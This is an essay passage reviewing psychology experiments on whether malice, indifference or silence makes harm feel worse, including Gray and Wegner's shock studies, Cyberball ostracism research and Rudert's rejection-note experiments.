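César Hidalgo and colleagues compared judgements of people and machines in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). They wrote dozens of scenarios in two versions, differing only in whether a person or a machine made the decision, and each American volunteer saw only one version. They concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Volunteers were often more forgiving of a human than of a machine when an accident injured someone. In scenarios about unfair treatment, such as discrimination in hiring, they often judged the human more harshly.

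If this pattern holds for more serious harms, a machine would gain little sympathy for never having hated anyone. Its victims' friends would judge it by the number of dead. They might also struggle to see its indifference as an insult, because they would have to believe that the machine has a view of people. In a 2024 paper, Minjoo Joo found that people who perceive more mind in an AI blame it more when something goes wrong. A company could therefore change how much people blame its product by giving it a friendly voice and a name, without changing how it makes decisions.

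Onlookers' sympathy is also easy to trigger. In *How low can you still go?*, Pagliaro, Teresi and Ballone (2025) showed people a robot or a human being left out by others. In a study of 172 people, onlookers reacted the same way to both. In a second study of 238, on a mock social media site, it made no difference whether the robot had humanlike features. Few participants would have said that the robot had a right to take part.

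### Shocks from the next room

The clearest evidence that victims respond to an attacker's attitude comes from an experiment on pain in Gray and Wegner's *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (2008). Each volunteer met a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters, and the two then sat in separate rooms. In each round, the partner chose which of two tasks the volunteer would do. In some rounds, the options were judging the pitch of musical tones or receiving an electric shock on the wrist and rating it from "not at all uncomfortable" to "extremely uncomfortable".

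In the intentional condition, the partner chose the shock. In the unintentional condition, the partner chose the tones, but the volunteer knew that the computer had reversed the choices without the partner's knowledge. Volunteers saw both the choice and the coming task on a screen, so they expected the shock in both conditions.

The 43 people whose ratings the researchers analysed rated the intended shocks at 3.62 out of 7 on average and the unintended ones at 3.00, although each person's shocks had the same strength throughout. Volunteers in the unintentional condition got used to the shocks and rated them lower as time went on, but those who thought their partner meant to shock them did not.

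Someone who rates an intended shock as more uncomfortable may be reporting a stronger sensation, or the unpleasantness of sitting next door to a person who keeps choosing to hurt them. The experiment doesn't separate these. It also didn't test indifference, because the partner in the unintentional condition had chosen the harmless task every time and, as far as the volunteer could tell, had tried to spare them. In terms of the weighing model, Gray and Wegner compared a negative weight with an apparently positive one and included no partner with a weight of zero.

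Kurt Gray confirmed this in a follow-up, *The Power of Good Intentions* (2012), which analysed 72 people in three conditions. The first two were like those of the original experiment. In the third, the benevolent condition, the partner chose shocks because she wrongly believed that each one earned the volunteer a ticket in a $50 lottery. The average ratings, adjusted for how much the shocks bothered people at the start, were 4.48 for malicious shocks, 4.23 for unintentional ones and 3.95 for benevolent ones.

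Gray also asked volunteers how far their partner had their best interests at heart. On a five-point scale, the malicious partner scored 2.63, the benevolent one 3.68 and the unintentional one 4.17. The partner who shocked them by accident seemed at least as well-meaning as the one trying to win them a prize. Whether volunteers thought the shock was intentional didn't predict their pain once Gray controlled for these ratings, but the ratings themselves did. The pain seems to depend less on whether the partner meant to deliver the shock than on how the partner regards the volunteer.

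Gray reports that all three conditions differed significantly. Judging by his standard errors, which measure how far chance could have shifted each average, the difference between malicious and benevolent shocks is convincing. But the difference between malicious and unintentional shocks is only about one and a half standard errors, which researchers normally treat as inconclusive. This replication therefore supports the original finding less strongly than it seems to.

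Another laboratory has found support for the effect of kindness. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015), in *Social redistribution of pain and money*, let volunteers divide 24 mild shocks between themselves and a stranger. They then delivered shocks according to some of these divisions, telling the recipients that either chance or another player had decided the split. Getting more shocks than the other person didn't by itself make the shocks hurt more, but they hurt less when the split came from someone's generosity.

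Gray did test open indifference, though in an experiment on taste rather than pain. He gave 87 passers-by on a campus a sweet that a stranger had supposedly chosen for them. Some got a note hoping the sweet would make them happy, and the others got one that began, "Whatever. I don't care." People rated the sweetness at 3.57 out of 5 with the kind note and 2.98 with the indifferent one, although the sweets were the same. No one got a malicious note, so we don't know how malice would have affected the ratings.

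### Injury and its aftermath

Intentional injuries also seem to do more lasting psychological damage outside the laboratory. In 2013 Patcho Santiago and colleagues reviewed studies that followed 35 groups of trauma survivors over time. Among survivors of unintentional events such as accidents and disasters, the median rate of post-traumatic stress disorder fell from 30.1 per cent after one month to 14.0 per cent after a year. Among survivors of intentional events such as assaults and combat, it rose from 11.8 per cent to 23.3 per cent.

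The figures for the two times come partly from different studies, so they don't track the same people getting better or worse. Events such as rapes and car crashes also differ in more than intention. Someone whose former partner attacked her may have to live in the same town as him, while someone hit by a lorry doesn't expect the same lorry to hit them again. Sorting events by intention also puts a driver who was sober and careful in the same group as one who was drunk and didn't care whom he hit. If disregard does its own psychological damage, these figures would not show it.

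Part of the extra distress may be fear of what comes next. *Model-based representational similarity analysis of blood-oxygen-level-dependent fMRI captures threat learning* reports on 26 people who received shocks depending on the choices of two partners, one of whom acted intentionally. The participants expected more shocks from the intentional partner and afterwards said they had received more, both for choices that led to shocks and for choices that didn't. It makes sense to be wary of someone who means to hurt you, because he may try again.

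Gray notes that this may not explain everything. People who hurt you because they think it is good for you are also likely to do it again, yet benevolent shocks hurt less than accidental ones.

### Left out of the game

Research on being ignored mostly uses a computer game called Cyberball. The volunteer believes she is tossing a ball with two other people, but the program controls both of the other players. After a while they throw only to each other. Volunteers then report how well the game met their needs for belonging, self-esteem, control and a sense that their existence matters. A 2015 analysis of 120 such studies found that exclusion lowers these scores by well over one standard deviation, a very large effect for psychology.

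Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to find a version of the game that wouldn't upset anyone. They told some volunteers that a computer controlled the other players. Exclusion upset these volunteers about as much as it upset those who believed the players were human. In a second study, the researchers also told some volunteers that the other players had instructions about where to throw. These volunteers had no reason to think the players had chosen to leave them out, but the instructions made little difference to how upset they were. *Excluded by Robots* (2021), which used physical robots, reports that earlier researchers had found similar effects with humanlike characters that volunteers knew were computer-generated.

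People dislike being excluded even when they benefit from it. Ilja van Beest and Kipling Williams ran a version of the game in which players lost money each time they caught the ball. Excluded players ended up with more money than included ones but still felt worse.

These results make it hard to interpret the distress as a response to being wronged. A computer that doesn't throw you the ball hasn't judged you unworthy, and most of the volunteers presumably knew that.

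### An insult or no reply

The psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that if everyone acted as though we didn't exist, we would feel such rage and despair that "the cruelest bodily tortures would be a relief". He reasoned that torture would at least show that we deserved some attention. In *When Silence is Not Golden*, Rudert, Hales and colleagues (2017) quote this passage and test a milder version of it in four studies.

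The first two studies used Cyberball. In one, some players caught no balls during the first 20 throws but three of the last ten. They scored 2.50 out of 5 for satisfied needs, compared with 2.10 for players the others ignored throughout and 3.44 for players the others included from the start. The benefit was gone a few minutes later. In the second study, a single throw near the end produced a smaller improvement, which could have been due to chance.

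For the other two studies, the researchers invented a flat-hunting game. Volunteers wrote short applications to share an apartment, supposedly with other players, and everyone turned them down. In the third study, 140 people each made two applications. One led to three rejections without any message, and the other led to four rejections, one with a kind note. People felt less hurt after the four rejections than after the three.

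In the fourth study, researchers recruited 249 Americans online and compared kind, neutral and hostile notes with silence. The writer of the hostile note said the applicant seemed "an awful person" and was pleased that the search would have to go on. The table gives average ratings on nine-point scales. Volunteers rated their needs and mood about a minute after a first round of questions.

| Note with the last rejection | How friendly people found it | Satisfied needs, after the delay | Mood, after the delay |
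|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 4.23 | 4.95 | 5.30 |
| Neutral | 3.09 | 5.23 | 5.71 |
| Hostile | 1.04 | 4.97 | 5.72 |
| None | 2.17 | 4.15 | 4.70 |

Immediately after the rejection, the notes made no significant difference. After the delay, people who had received a note felt better than those who had not, and the hostile note helped about as much as the kind one.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The researchers mainly compared all three notes together with silence, and they don't report a separate test of the hostile note. With about 62 people in each group, the gap between 4.97 and 4.15 is roughly two standard errors, so it is probably real but could easily be much smaller. Almost any message would also raise the score for one of the four needs, the sense that one's existence matters, because the writer must have known that the applicant existed. But this can't explain why mood improved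 too.

Two other explanations are possible. One is that silence leaves people wondering why nobody wanted them, but Rudert and colleagues found no sign that this accounted for the results. The other is that a nasty note makes it easy to blame the writer. The researchers think this is less likely, because people also found silence very unfriendly and could have blamed the silent players in the same way.

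The hostile note isn't pure malice either. The writer ends it by claiming not to care where the applicant lives, as long as it is somewhere else. The silent players knew about the applicant, since they had rejected her, so if they were indifferent, it was a very mild form of unconcern.

In a 2015 paper, Jane O'Reilly, Sandra Robinson and colleagues compared ostracism and harassment at work. People in their first study thought ignoring a colleague was less harmful and more acceptable than harassing one. But in surveys of employees, those who reported ostracism had a weaker sense of belonging and poorer wellbeing than those who reported harassment. Ostracism was also the better predictor of who had left the organisation a few years later.

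These surveys are correlational. Unhappy people may be quicker to notice that nobody invited them to lunch, and co-workers may avoid them because they are unhappy. Lisa Zadro and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2005 role-play of a train journey, in which each volunteer's two neighbours either ignored or insulted him. The ignored volunteers reported lower satisfaction of their needs than the insulted ones.

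Much of this ostracism isn't indifference. Mancini (2026), in *Emotional reactions following silent treatment*, describes the silent treatment as deliberately ignoring someone, which takes effort and attention. A husband who refuses to speak to his wife for a week has to keep her in mind. If she finds this worse than shouting, she may be comparing two kinds of hostility.

### Why the two findings are compatible

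The experiments seem to conflict. Gray and Wegner's volunteers found a shock worse when somebody meant it, so they seem to prefer an attacker who has nothing against them. But Rudert's applicants, who recovered better from an insult than from silence, seem to prefer one who at least notices them.

The results conflict only if an accident and silence are treated as the same thing. In Gray's experiments, the partner who caused a shock by accident was trying to choose something harmless, and volunteers rated her highest for goodwill. The silent flatmates gave no sign of goodwill. People could, without contradiction, rank the well-meaning partner first, the hostile flatmate second and the silent flatmate last, and still prefer the silent flatmate to someone who enjoys giving them shocks. The two sets of experiments don't rule out either ranking.

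The harms also differ. A shock hurts whether or not anyone is paying attention, and a hostile partner makes it worse. Similarly, a man with a broken leg doesn't feel better if the driver who hit him also insults him. But for someone who wanted a reply to her application, being ignored is the main part of the injury, and even a rude reply removes some of it.

To compare malice with indifference, researchers would have to keep the injury the same and change only the attitude. They could give every volunteer the same shocks and have the partner explain her choice of task in one of four ways. She might say that she had picked the other task and the computer had reversed it, that she was sorry but needed the money the task would earn her, that she didn't care which task the volunteer got, or that she hoped the shocks hurt. Comparing the last two groups would test the difference between indifference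 and malice, which existing studies leave open. The results would still come from volunteers who know that the shocks are safe and that they will soon go home.

### What feelings reveal about wrongs

These experiments show that people mind how others regard them, not only what others do to them, which gives us a practical reason to avoid both contempt and neglect. If you know that a short explanation would make a rejection easier for someone to bear, and you could write one in a minute, leaving it out does her some extra harm. Your attitude has then made the outcome worse for her, so the two outcomes are no longer the same.

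Inferring a separate wrong from the feelings is harder, because either can occur without the other. The Cyberball players felt ignored by a computer that couldn't wrong them. The woman in the rubble felt nothing, although the foreman wronged her gravely.

People can also feel less hurt without feeling less resentful. In Rudert's second study, the players whom the others brought back into the game with a few throws of the ball felt better, but they were no less hostile towards the others and no readier to forgive them. The flat-hunters recovered better after a hostile note than after silence, even though they rated the note as less friendly, with an average almost at the bottom of the scale. Their opinion of the flatmate is better evidence of how badly they were treated than their mood is, and on that evidence the insult was worse than the silence.

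Onlookers' judgements are at least about right and wrong, and philosophers rely on the same kind of judgement when they compare the two bombers. But onlookers can be mistaken about the damage, as Ames and Fiske found, and the people O'Reilly surveyed seem to have underestimated how much it hurts to be ignored by colleagues. A judgement deserves more trust if people still hold it once they know the facts. Someone might think the malicious killer worse only because she imagines that his victims suffered more, and change her mind when she accepts that they didn't.

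None of the victims in these studies died, which limits what we can learn from their reactions about being destroyed. Rudert and colleagues describe sensitivity to exclusion as an early warning, which evolved because people who noticed their group turning away from them could still do something about it. Fear of a malicious attacker similarly helps people deal with what may happen next. Rudert and colleagues also mention interviews in which people who had endured years of silence said they would have preferred physical abuse. These people had to go on living in a house where nobody would speak to them, and even an angry husband might one day listen. Someone who is about to die will have no later conversation in which the killer's attention could help her.
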